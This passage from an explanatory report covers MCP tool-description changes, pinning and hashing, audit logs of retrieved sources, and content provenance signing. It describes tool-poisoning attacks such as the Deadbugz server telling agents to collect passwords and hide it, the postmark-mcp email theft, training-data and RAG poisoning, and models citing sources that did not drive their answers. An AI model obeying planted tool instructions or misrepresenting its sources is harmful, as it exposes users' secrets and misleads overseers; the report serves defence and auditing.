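Among the 6,699 servers that had several versions and source code Kraishan could scan, those with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity security finding. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so their chance of such a finding was less than 2.96 times as high. For example, if 8% of servers without silent changes had one, about 20% of servers with silent changes would.

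Kraishan checked by hand 294 warnings from a program that searches code for suspicious patterns, and judged 56% of them correct. Accuracy ranged from 17% to 93% depending on the type of problem. Allowing for false alarms reduced the share of all scanned servers with a serious problem from 11.1% to about 7.6%. Most of these problems were services that anyone on the network could reach without logging in, which has no obvious connection to rewording a tool's description.

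Kraishan suggests that careless development leads to both silent changes and security problems, and does not claim that the changes cause the problems. Size could also explain some of the association, since the odds ratio of 2.96 does not adjust for it. In a separate analysis, servers with more code had more serious findings, and a large project may also publish more versions, which gives it more chances to change the description. A registry could still use frequent changes as an easy way to choose which servers to inspect first, but a publisher who stopped editing descriptions would not make the code safer.

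A server's number of stars had almost no correlation with its number of findings, although the most popular tenth of servers did somewhat better than the least popular. These results are for MCP servers and may not hold for the libraries that Context7 ranks, but they are a reason to be cautious about using stars as a sign of trustworthiness.

### An email server with one added line

The clearest malicious case predates the census. In September 2025, the security company Koi found that a tool server called postmark-mcp was secretly copying users' emails to an outside address. The server let AI assistants send email through Postmark, a commercial email service, and anyone could download it from npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages.

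Postmark had nothing to do with the package. According to Koi, a developer copied the company's genuine code from GitHub and published it on npm under the same name. Fifteen versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that blind-copied every email to the outside address, while the assistant still sent each message normally and reported success.

It is unclear how long the harmless versions had been available. Koi describes a tool that can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious, but *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), from Thailand's cybersecurity agency ThaiCERT, dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, all fifteen harmless versions were released within two days.

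The damage is uncertain too. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi, which sells software to block such packages, guessed that 300 organisations were using it and losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but it had no count of either. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but this didn't remove copies that people had already installed.

### Pinning the approved description

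Pinning means recording what the user approved and refusing to accept anything else without asking. When the user approves a tool, the client computes a content hash, a short fingerprint of the tool's description. It computes the hash again whenever it receives the description. If the hashes differ, the client blocks the tool, shows the user the old and new text side by side, and asks for approval again.

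A changed hash shows only that a tool's description is different. The hash changes when the weather tool's new description adds the words "in Celsius", which the user sees are harmless and approves, but it also changes when the description adds an instruction to read the user's password files first. The client therefore also needs to keep the old text and display the difference clearly.

Free software can already check approved tools for later changes. PyPI's *mcpseal* describes a small program that records a hash of each approved tool's name, description and input schema, then blocks the tool if any of them changes. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a checkpoint between agents and servers that scans tool definitions for malicious changes and other attacks.

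The client has to compare tool descriptions with the approved versions every time it fetches them, because checking only at the start of a connection can miss an attack. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server that the security company Pillar found in August 2026. It offered tools for formatting and summarising text, and their first descriptions were harmless, so a quick test would have found nothing wrong. After a client had used the tools three times, the server returned new descriptions that told the agent to look for passwords and keys and to hide this from the user.

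The person behind Deadbugz tried to spread it by proposing changes to 23 public software projects in 74 minutes. None had merged the changes through GitHub's normal process when Pillar checked. Fogel recommends the same remedy of fingerprinting each definition at approval and asking for approval again when it changes.

Frequent harmless changes make this harder to use. In the census, about 13% of new versions had a rewritten description. If tool definitions changed equally often, someone with 20 servers that each released a weekly update would get two or three approval requests a week, nearly all for harmless changes. People who see many requests may stop reading them. To reduce the burden, a client could ask only about changed tools that can send, delete or pay for things, and block other changed tools until someone has time to review them.

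### What MCP and its registry require

The current MCP specification, released on 28 July 2026, allows a server's list of tools to change over time. A server that supports change notices should send one to any client that has subscribed to them. The rules for listing tools and announcing changes contain no instruction for the client to compare the new definitions with the approved ones or to ask the user for approval again.

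Other rules help only a little. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but someone who sees a request to send an email may not know that the tool's description has changed. It also requires clients to distrust annotations, which are optional notes about how a tool behaves, unless they come from a trusted server, but a user who has approved a server may well regard it as trusted.

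The specification also forbids the list of tools from changing as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. Deadbugz seems to have broken this rule. A rule for servers helps honest developers build predictable software, but it does not stop someone who intends to steal passwords, so clients have to check for themselves.

Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), added in July, requires servers to state how long a client may treat a list of tools as fresh, for example five minutes. This period is only a hint, and the server may change the list sooner. The hint helps the client decide when to fetch a new copy but does not indicate whether the new copy is safe.

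A stronger proposal would require servers to publish a hash of every tool. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) listed it as still open on 1 May, and the July list of changes from the Model Context Protocol (2026) does not include it. Published hashes would make changes easier to track, but a malicious operator could publish a new hash with the new description, so users would still need their own record of the version they approved.

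The registry stores successive versions of a server's summary, packages and remote addresses, but not its tool definitions. Kraishan wants it to store those too, to publish machine-readable differences between versions, and to require fresh consent when a service moves to another host. This would be a substantial improvement because a client could learn of a change before the agent used the server.

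Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* cites 2025 research by Elastic Security Labs, which found that most existing clients did not request new approval when tool descriptions changed. HOL's *MCP Tool Poisoning* describes a related flaw that Check Point Research disclosed. Once one member of a team had approved a configuration file, the software trusted any later edit to it, including one that replaced the approved server with an attacker's program.

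### What an unchanged description can hide

Pinning the description would not have caught the Postmark impostor, because the added line was in the program. The description could stay unchanged and still be true, since the tool did send email, but it left out the extra recipient.

Pinning the program would have worked better, because a team that had fixed its installation at version 1.0.15 would not have received the malicious line until someone chose to upgrade. That team would still have been using an impostor's software, and a team that first installed version 1.0.16 would have pinned the malicious version. Pinning preserves whatever the user approved, so the first approval needs a check, such as confirming that the email company's own website links to the package.

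Registries do not reliably make that check for the user. CYFIRMA's *Exploitation of Model Context Protocol in Agentic AI Deployments* reports that nine of eleven public MCP registries accepted a malicious test server without review. A description can also be wrong from the start without malice. Promptfoo summarises research from early 2026 on servers whose code does not match their descriptions. The hash would not reveal such an error, because it would still match the original description.

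Pinning the program is not enough either when the service runs on someone else's computers. Context7's public code covers only the part that connects to the agent, while the parts that collect and process documentation are private. In February 2026, a user could have kept the program and the tool description unchanged and still received a stranger's new instructions in an answer.

Hashing doesn't suit a tool's answers, because live data such as weather is supposed to change. As with web pages, it is more practical to limit what the agent can do without approval. A person who reviewed the outgoing email, including the blind-copy field, could have spotted the Postmark theft. But the impostor added that field inside the server, after the assistant had made its request, so a client that displayed only the request would have shown nothing unusual.

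### When pinned documentation goes stale

A team could pin a library's documentation by saving a copy, reviewing it and letting its agent read only that copy. This would stop strangers from slipping in new instructions, but the agent would also miss corrections and new functions. If the saved copy contained a malicious instruction from before 23 February, Upstash's fix would not remove it.

Pinned programs can also be unsafe. VulnCheck's advisory, *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions*, lists versions up to 2.1.2 as affected, so a team that had pinned version 2.1.2 and never reviewed that choice would still be running a version with a known flaw.

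A short delay before each upgrade is a reasonable compromise. If ThaiCERT's dates are right, the malicious Postmark version came out on 17 September 2025. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a warning in a public database of malicious packages, followed on 26 September. A team that waited two weeks before installing any new version would have seen the warning first. It would also get urgent security fixes two weeks late, unless it made an exception for them. An attacker could try to exploit that exception by passing off a malicious update as an urgent fix.

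A project that uses an old version of a library needs the manual for that version, so a fixed copy can be more useful than the latest documentation. Context7 normally keeps only the newest documentation it finds, and a library's owner has to set up older versions. If the newest manual describes a function that the old version lacks, an agent that follows it will write code that fails. The older manual stays valid for as long as the project uses that version of the library, so the team can pin both together and replace both when it upgrades.

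An agent can read the manual from that pinned, reviewed copy, but it should check security advisories live. If a project uses lodash 4.17.11, the agent needs the 4.17.11 manual to call the library's functions correctly and current advisories to learn that version 4.17.12 fixed a security flaw.

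## Records that let an auditor reconstruct what a system read

An auditor who wants to know why an AI system's answer was wrong needs the text the system read, so someone has to save that text when the system reads it. Most AI systems leave their users with only a link, but a team that pins a software manual keeps a copy of the text its agent used.

### Why a link is not enough

Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) sampled about 90,000 pages from each year of Common Crawl's archives from 2013 to 2023. By October 2023, a quarter of the pages no longer existed, including 38% of those from 2013 and 8% of those from 2023. In most cases, the website still worked but the page was gone.

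Pew counted only vanished pages. A page that still loads but with different text can mislead an auditor more, because nothing shows that the text has changed. In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) measured this content drift in web pages cited by academic papers. To work out what a page contained when it was cited, they looked for one archived copy from before the citing paper's publication and one from after. If the two copies matched, the researchers treated that text as the cited version and compared it with the live page.

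*reference rot is worse than you think* (2016), a blog post, reports that the pages behind 184,065 of 241,091 references, about three quarters, had changed. The figure probably includes many trivial changes, and most of the links were years old. A later study of doctoral theses, summarised in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026), found drift in about half of the references and dead links in 23%.

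Some links that AI systems cite never worked. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that 5–18% of links from ten older systems did not open, depending on the system. Dead links with no copy in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old pages, made up 3–13% of all links. The researchers counted these as invented, although some may be real pages that nobody archived. The difference matters to an auditor because an invented address is evidence that the model made up its citation, while a dead link to a real page means that evidence has been lost.

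Developers can fix much of this with little effort. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links before they finished an answer, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1%.

A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, then fetched the cited pages and asked a language model whether each page supported the sentence that cited it. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links opened, but the pages supported the claims in only 39–77% of cases. When the researchers allowed more searching by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the supported share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

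The check used each page as it stood after the model had written its report, so it could not show whether the model had misread a page or the page had since been edited. This matters little if the check happens within hours, but a complaint may prompt a check months later, when the page is more likely to have changed.

### What to save

The table lists what a system should record for each source it reads.

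| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Address, including any redirect | Find the publisher and the current page |
| Publisher's revision number | Request the exact version, if the publisher keeps old ones |
| Dates on the page and any validity interval | Check whether the guidance applied on the day of the answer |
| Retrieval time and the age of any cached copy | Place the reading before or after an edit |
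| Stored copy of the raw file | Read everything the publisher sent, including tables and hidden text |
| Hash of the raw file | Detect any later change to the file |
| Hash of the extracted text | Tell a change of wording from a change of layout |
| Passages shown to the model, within the full prompt | See whether the software dropped an important sentence |
| Model version and settings | Run the same request again |
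| The passage that supports each claim | Check one sentence without rereading every source |

The passages are probably the most valuable thing to record, because they are small and the only part of a page that could have influenced the answer. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, propose logging the list of search results, the results that went into the prompt, the complete prompt and the answer. They also record where each passage starts and ends in the prompt, so an auditor can trace any phrase back to its source.

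An auditor needs the stored copy of the page as well as the passages. If the software cut a sentence stating a limit on a treatment, the auditor can detect the omission only by checking that copy.

Linking claims to source passages is easiest while the system is writing. Onweller and colleagues note that Anthropic's Citations API already returns the position of the cited text within a source document.

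### How hashing works

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so changing the case of one letter gives a completely different result. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

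As with pinned tool descriptions, a failed match does not show what changed. Nor can anyone turn a hash back into the original page.

The system should store two hashes for each web page, one of the raw file and one of the extracted article, because the raw file often changes when the article doesn't. If a news box beside a medical article updates every hour, the raw file's hash changes every hour, while the article's hash stays the same until somebody edits the article. The system should also record which extraction program and version it used, since a new version might handle spaces or tables differently and produce a new hash from an unchanged page.

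### Formats that already exist

Developers can express much of this record in existing formats. W3C PROV, a 2013 standard from the web's main standards body, describes how things came to exist. It has three basic types: entities, such as documents; activities, such as writing a summary; and agents, such as people, organisations or programs. For an AI summary, the record could state that the writing activity "used" a particular copy of a guideline and that the summary "was derived from" that copy. PROV records these relationships but does not store the guideline or check whether the summary is accurate.

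With Memento, another specification from 2013, a program sends an archive a web address and a date, and the archive returns the copy captured closest to that date, along with the time of capture. Memento can only find copies that an archive has already made, and the closest one may be weeks away from the date the auditor needs.

Robust Links, a related project, has authors archive a page when they cite it. According to *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion*, the link then carries extra data that lets readers open either the live page or the archived one. In Robust Links' *Reference List Demo (JavaScript)* (2015), a small arrow next to each reference opens these options. An AI system could add the same data to its citations automatically.

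Wikipedia gives every saved edit a revision number and a permanent address. Citing that address is much better than citing the article, which may change within minutes. The citation still doesn't replace a stored copy, because an old revision can load current versions of its images and templates, and administrators can hide revisions from the public.

### An audit of a medical summary

Suppose that on 10 March a clinic's AI assistant writes a summary for patients who take a heart drug. The summary tells them to have a kidney test every 12 months and links to a hospital's online guideline. On 14 April the hospital changes "12 months" to "3 months" without announcing it. On 8 June a patient's daughter follows the link, sees the shorter interval and complains that the assistant got it wrong.

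The auditor uses the full record to check whether the stored copy supports the claim and whether that copy matches the live page on this point. The copy from 10 March recommends a test every 12 months, which supports the summary, but the live page now recommends one every 3 months. The assistant reported the page correctly, and the page changed afterwards.

Other results would have pointed elsewhere:

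| Stored copy supports the claim | Live page matches the stored copy | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The assistant reported the page correctly. If the claim is wrong, the page is wrong too |
| Yes | No | The page changed after the assistant read it |
| No | Yes | The assistant or its software misread the page |
| No | No | The assistant or its software misread the page, which has also changed since |

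When both answers are yes and the claim is false, the publisher made the mistake, but the clinic may share the blame if it chose a poor source. The daughter might also have misunderstood the guideline.

When the copy supports the claim but the live page differs, the auditor would still have to ask the hospital which version is right. If new research led the hospital to shorten the interval, the summary was correct in March and became outdated in April. If "12" was a typing error, the summary was wrong from the start because of the hospital's mistake. Either way, the clinic kept handing out the summary for almost two months after the change, so the auditor should also ask whether anyone was responsible for rechecking it.

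When the copy does not support the claim, the saved passages help locate the fault. Suppose the guideline had recommended a test every 12 months for patients under 65 and every 3 months for everyone else. If the passages contain only the first half of that sentence, the software cut the text in the wrong place. If they contain both halves, the model failed to use the second.

The last row of the table is the easiest to misjudge. Suppose that in March the hospital's guideline recommended a test every 6 months, the assistant wrote every 12 months, and the hospital happened to change its advice to 12 in April. Anyone who follows the link in June will find that the page agrees with the summary, although the claim had no support when the assistant wrote it.

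### The same audit with less evidence

Now suppose the clinic kept only the link, the retrieval time and a hash of the extracted text. The auditor hashes the text extracted from the live page, and the result differs from the hash recorded in March. The page has changed, but the difference could be a new testing interval or a new telephone number, so the auditor cannot tell whether the March page supported the summary.

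If the hashes had matched, the auditor could have used the live page as the stored copy and completed the whole check. A hash alone is therefore enough only when the text has not changed, and the auditor needs the hash least in that case.

The hash becomes more useful if the auditor finds a copy of the page elsewhere. Suppose the Wayback Machine has a copy from 20 February that says "12 months" and one from 2 May that says "3 months". The auditor runs the clinic's extraction program on the February copy and gets the hash recorded in March. The match shows that the assistant's software extracted the same text, even though the archive made its copy 18 days earlier. The hospital could also supply an old file from its own records, and the auditor would not have to take it on trust, because the hash would reveal any alteration.

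An auditor who has only a link sees "3 months" on the live page and "12 months" in the summary, and may well conclude that the assistant misread its source. The two archived copies would cast doubt on that conclusion but could not settle the question, because the hospital might have changed the page on 1 March or on 14 April. Without a hash, the auditor cannot tell which version the assistant read.

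An auditor who has only a link can reconstruct what a system read if archived copies from before and after the reading agree. Jones and colleagues used this method and found matching copies for only about 30% of the references they studied. According to *Reference rot is worse than you think*, the page had changed between the two copies for 334,662 of the 648,253 references that had both, or about 52%.

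### From a false source to everything that used it

An auditor can also use the same records to trace an error in a source to the documents it affected. Suppose the hospital confirms in July that "12 months" was an error, introduced on 1 March and corrected on 14 April. The clinic now needs to find every summary, letter and leaflet that relied on the wrong figure.

A search by address finds everything that used the page, including February summaries based on the correct version. Limiting the results to retrievals between 1 March and 14 April removes most of these, but the clinic should also include later retrievals that used a cached copy. A search by text hash finds everything based on exactly the same text, even if the assistant found it on another website. It would miss a version that has the same error but a corrected comma, so the clinic should use both searches and then look for the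 false sentence in the saved passages.

The search should then continue to documents based on the affected ones. A nurse might have copied the interval from the summary into a leaflet that never linked to the guideline. If the clinic recorded in PROV that the leaflet was derived from the summary, a program can use that record to find the leaflet. Otherwise, the clinic has to search its leaflets for the wrong interval and will probably miss some.

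This kind of recall works only if the system kept records for answers nobody had complained about. In March, the clinic could not have known which of its hundreds of sources would turn out to be wrong.

### A test of hashes on millions of images

The best evidence on how hashes perform on the changing web comes from research on training data. Many image training sets are lists of links and captions, so each researcher who uses one has to download the images again. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could exploit the gap between listing and download by buying expired domain names. The attacker can then serve any image from the old address, while the caption in the list stays the same.

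For about $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired domain names to control 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M. To test whether so few images could do damage, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of the collection and trained a model on it. The attack succeeded 60% of the time when the aim was to have one chosen picture misclassified, and more than 90% of the time when it was to have a picture flagged as obscene. The researchers also bought some expired names and recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They served no images and found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack.

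Their remedy was to publish a hash of every image with its link, so that download software could reject anything that had changed. Six of the datasets now do this. Two older collections of face images had already included hashes, but most of the programs people used to download them never checked the hashes.

The researchers measured how many images this remedy would discard, using a collection of 3.3 million images from 2018 for which they had the original files. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, and a strict check would have rejected all of them. When a website resizes an image or saves it in another format, the hash can change even if no viewer would notice a difference.

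Some hashes stay the same when an image changes only slightly. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on them for security, because an attacker can design a harmful image that produces the expected hash.

An auditor has an easier task than the download software, which must accept or reject each image without an original to compare it to. If the clinic kept its March copy, an auditor who finds a failed hash check only has to compare the two texts, and can see within seconds whether the hospital changed a testing interval or a telephone number.

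Stored copies can also preserve an attack. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of all its articles and copies them in a predictable order, so a vandal could edit each article just before it is copied. Editors might remove the false text within minutes, but it would stay in the snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got false edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. For training data, they suggest holding each snapshot for a day or so and applying corrections from trusted editors before release. An auditor needs the uncorrected version, because that is what the system read.

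### Tracing a wrong answer to the text behind it

Even a good record may contain dozens of passages, and the auditor has to find the one responsible for the output. Researchers have built several programs to do this, mainly to find texts that an attacker has planted in a document collection.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presented RAGForensics, the first system for tracing a wrong answer back to the poisoned texts that caused it. It takes a question and the wrong answer a user has reported, retrieves the five best-matching texts, and asks a language model whether each one would lead a system to that answer. It removes the texts it flags and searches again until it has five it considers harmless. Across three types of attack and three datasets, it classified 97.4–99.6% of texts correctly.

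RAGForensics also tests whether the sources caused the error. It removes the suspect texts and reruns the original question. If the system still gives the same wrong answer, the error probably came from the model's training.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, tested RAGForensics on four other attacks, which make a system refuse to answer. It missed 54–87% of the planted texts. Instructions inside those texts seem to have misled the model judging them.

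Their own program, RAGOrigin, does not ask a model for a verdict. It gives each text a score:

responsibility score = average of (similarity to the question, relevance to the question, influence on the wrong answer)

The program measures a text's influence as the probability that a small language model assigns to the wrong answer when given only that text. It puts all three measures on a common scale, divides the texts into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and treats the high-scoring group as planted. It was 97–100% accurate across two datasets and nine types of attack. Each search took about two seconds and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

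These rates come from favourable conditions. The researchers planted five texts for each question and examined only successful attacks. A single sentence in a long Reddit thread, such as the one about Sol Azteca, would give the programs much less to find. Both programs also search a collection that the operator controls. Live web pages may have changed since the system read them, so an auditor of a web-based system would have to run the programs on stored copies.

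Cui and Liu's program, RAGCharacter, uses the log to look for the exact words responsible for a wrong answer, such as that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It hides one passage at a time, reruns the request and records which omission changes the answer most. It then repeats this with the sentences in that passage, and finally with shorter phrases.

The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of marked text that was planted with the share of planted text that the program marked. A perfect score is 1. Averaged over six models, RAGCharacter scored 0.86 to 0.98 on one dataset and 0.69 to 0.96 on the other, depending on the attack. Earlier methods that flag whole passages scored below 0.35.

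The test was easier than it sounds because it covered only answers that matched a planted false answer. On the harder dataset, five of the six models gave other, untraceable answers in roughly 25–48% of cases. The program also normally finds the scored phrase by searching the passages for the wrong answer's wording, which works for "Sydney" but would not for a summary that combined two sources into a new mistake.

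Rerunning a request also requires the original model. If the company has withdrawn it, the auditor can try a newer one, but the passage that caused the original error might not affect a different model.

### Citations that did not drive the answer

Checking the source a system cited is no substitute for these records, because a model can answer from memory and then attach whichever passage seems to fit. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalization. The cited page may support the claim even though it had no influence on it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that the text of an answer cannot reveal the difference, because the model could write identical words either way.

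Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily they could change which source a model cites. They asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, who played the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added four words from the model's answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

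Citations moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on one based on other web pages. Without the added words, the model almost never cited the altered passage for the same claim. Three search agents built on the same model did about as badly, even though their training had rewarded correct answers. The test could have missed differences smaller than about seven percentage points.

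The experiment shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a document, but not that the model had ignored the Ledger article the first time. The rates are therefore only a rough guide to how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. Larger models may behave differently.

An auditor should not treat citations as a list of what caused an answer. When looking for documents affected by the hospital's error, the clinic should include every summary whose prompt contained the false sentence, whether or not the summary cited it. Rerunning the request without that sentence gives better evidence of its effect. If the answer changes, the sentence probably mattered, but the auditor should repeat the test several times because models can give different answers to the same prompt. If the answer stays the same, another passage or the model's memory may have been enough to produce it.

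### Storage, copyright and privacy

Keeping everything a system reads can be expensive. Suppose a research agent reads 100 pages for each report. At 20 kilobytes of text per page, a million reports would need about 2 terabytes, which is cheap to store. If the system also kept the raw pages with their images, at 2 megabytes each, it would need about 200 terabytes. Many reports will use the same pages, so the system can save space by storing each distinct file once and using its hash as its name.

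Copying may also be restricted. Carlini and colleagues say many datasets contain links instead of images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. A private copy for audits is less exposed than a published one, but a publisher's terms may still forbid it. Some pages block automatic archiving, and Ahmed and colleagues' software saved only 39 of 87 official medical pages.

Privacy is harder to protect, because the log contains users' questions as well as web pages. The clinic's record might reveal which patients take the heart drug. Replacing personal details with hashes gives limited protection, since anyone can hash every possible date of birth and look for a match. A reasonable compromise is to store patients' identities separately from the sources, restrict who can connect them, and delete the full text after a fixed period. If the clinic deletes its copies after three months, it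 could still investigate the June complaint, but it would have only hashes to investigate a complaint made in September.

### Logs that the operator can rewrite

The clinic keeps its own log, so a dishonest employee could alter it after the complaint. They could replace the stored page with one that supports the summary, compute a new hash and enter a date in March. The record would still be consistent, so an auditor who saw only the clinic's files would find nothing wrong.

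A common safeguard is to include the hash of each log entry in the next entry, so that changing one entry changes every hash after it. This exposes a careless alteration, but an employee who controls the whole log could recompute the chain from the altered entry onwards.

To prevent this, the clinic can send its latest hash each night to an independent timestamping service, which returns a signed statement that it received the hash at that time. The service never sees the patients' data or the stored pages. If somebody rewrites the March entries in June, the new chain will not match the hash the service signed in March. The auditor has to trust the service or use several, and the clinic must not be able to choose which signed statements to hand over.

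A timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time, but not that it was complete or true when the clinic made it. The software could have left out an embarrassing source or stored a false page on 10 March itself. To guard against that, the system could have an independent archive save the page at the moment of reading. The two copies might still differ without any tampering, because some websites show AI agents different text from what they show other visitors. In that case, the operator's own copy may be the only evidence of what the system received.

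## Signed provenance and record-keeping law

An operator can falsify its own log, so an auditor would rather have a copy of the source that the publisher has digitally signed. To sign a file, the publisher uses a secret key to compute a code from the file's contents. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key made the code and that not even one character of the file has changed since.

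If the hospital had signed its online guideline on kidney tests and the clinic had kept a signed copy, a dishonest employee could not have changed the testing interval in that copy without the hospital's key. Most websites use HTTPS, which protects a page on its way to the reader but leaves no signature that an auditor could check months later.

### How Content Credentials work

The best-known standard for signed media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The coalition calls its signed records Content Credentials, and C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) describes their parts. If the clinic's AI assistant issued its summary for heart patients as a PDF, the process would work like this:

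1. The software creates a manifest, a record that travels with the file.
2. It adds assertions, which are statements about the file. One might state that an AI system created the summary on 10 March. Another contains a hash of the summary, which ties the manifest to that exact text.
3. It lists source material as ingredients. An ingredient can be an earlier version of the file, something pasted into it, or an input to the AI model.
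4. It gathers references to the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a secret key.
5. When a patient opens the PDF, a checking program recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers.

The signature protects the list of ingredients, but the credential doesn't usually contain the ingredients themselves. C2PA explains that a later reader therefore cannot check them the way they can check the finished file. Instead, when the software adds an ingredient, it checks any credential the ingredient has and records the result. If a source has no credential, as with most web pages, the checking program reports only that its origin is unknown. An auditor would still need the clinic's stored copy of the guideline.

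### Recording the web pages behind a text

Version 2.4 of the standard, released in April 2026, lets developers record the web sources behind a generated text but does not require them to. Its "inputTo" label covers anything an AI model used as input to create a file. C2PA's guidance gives examples for prompts, reference images, model settings and training data, but none for a page the model found through a search. A developer could still list the hospital's guideline under this label, include the passages the model read and mark where they appear on the page. Without a shared convention, two companies might record the same page in different ways, and an auditor's software might recognise only one of the records.

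Privacy is a bigger obstacle. C2PA warns that prompts and other inputs may contain personal information. Because a credential travels with the file, a patient's question could reach everyone who receives the summary. A clinic could avoid this by keeping the question and passages in its private log and putting only a hash of that log entry in the credential.

Support for text is recent. In January 2026, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, described it as limited to formats such as Office documents and PDFs. C2PA (2026) announced support for plain text in February, with version 2.3. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists the three methods in version 2.4. An AI pipeline could easily lose the credential with any of them:

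| Method | Where the credential goes | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Web page code | An element in the page's header | Converting the page to plain text |
| Comment block | A comment in source code or the opening lines of a document | Deleting comments |
| Invisible characters | The end of the text | Copying only part of the text, or cleaning out unusual characters |

AI systems usually convert a page to plain text before the model reads it, so they would have to check the signature before that step. A developer who removes invisible characters to protect a model from hidden instructions might also accidentally delete credentials stored in those characters. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for a program that uses this method, the standard reserves invisible characters for cases where no other method is feasible.

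*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of how well 130 invisible characters survive ordinary copying. All 130 survived on every web platform tested, but only 20 came through a PDF intact and still invisible. The test did not include C2PA credentials, so it is only a rough guide to how well those credentials would survive.

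### Proof of origin and proof of truth

A signature would not have exposed the CDC's rewritten page on autism, because the agency published the page itself. Nor would it have exposed the false advance on the war map if the editor had access to a publishing system that signed every update. The institute might have stopped that edit by requiring a second person to approve each signature, but only because that person would have looked at the map.

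Signing would still have provided evidence in the CDC case. Anyone with a signed copy of the earlier page could have proved, without relying on an archive, that the agency had published the opposite conclusion. Signing would have helped less in finding out who changed the map, since C2PA's core standard does not identify individual people.

A signature lets a reader detect whether a cache, an archive or a dishonest operator altered the text after signing. It also prevents impersonation as long as the publisher keeps its key secret, so a scammer who invents a support number for Lufthansa cannot sign the page as Lufthansa. But an AI system would notice a missing signature only if it expected one, and most genuine pages are unsigned.

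A valid signature does not show that a statement is true or up to date. If the UK government had signed a page in 2025 giving the minimum wage as £12.21, the signature would still be valid today, although the rate has been £12.71 since April. Young and colleagues likewise note that readers' trust in signed content should depend on how far they trust the signer. A system that automatically ranked signed pages above unsigned ones could therefore put a false official claim above an accurate but unsigned study.

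C2PA's specification also leaves gaps in the proof of origin. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) and found that an attacker could replace a credential's timestamp without detection. Some verification programs also accepted revoked keys. Nikon revoked a camera's certificate in November 2025 after someone used the camera to sign an AI-generated image. Months later, one program still rated the signature valid, while another rated it invalid.

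Credentials can also stop working. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for uses such as legal evidence. An operator that saves signed pages should therefore check each signature on the day it saves the page, record the result and get a timestamp for the saved copy from an independent service.

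### Credentials that never reach the reader

Many platforms remove credentials from uploaded files. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test with one video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Reporters confirmed that the file had a Content Credential and posted it on eight platforms, all of which removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, and viewers had to open the description to see this.

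Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, ran two audits of how often platforms label AI content. *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* reports that five large platforms repeatedly failed to do so across 516 posts. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports the results of a second audit, which used more than 200 AI-generated images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%, while YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

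These percentages do not measure how often credentials survive, because a platform can read a credential, add its own label and then delete the credential. Some of the failures also occurred because the AI tool had not attached a credential. Neither Indicator nor the Washington Post tested text.

If a file's credential is missing, C2PA lets software find a stored copy by using a watermark hidden in the file or a fingerprint computed from it. This works better for images than for text. Young and colleagues note that paraphrasing can defeat text watermarks and that short passages are hard to check. An AI summary is a paraphrase, so a watermark in the hospital's guideline would probably not survive in the clinic's summary.

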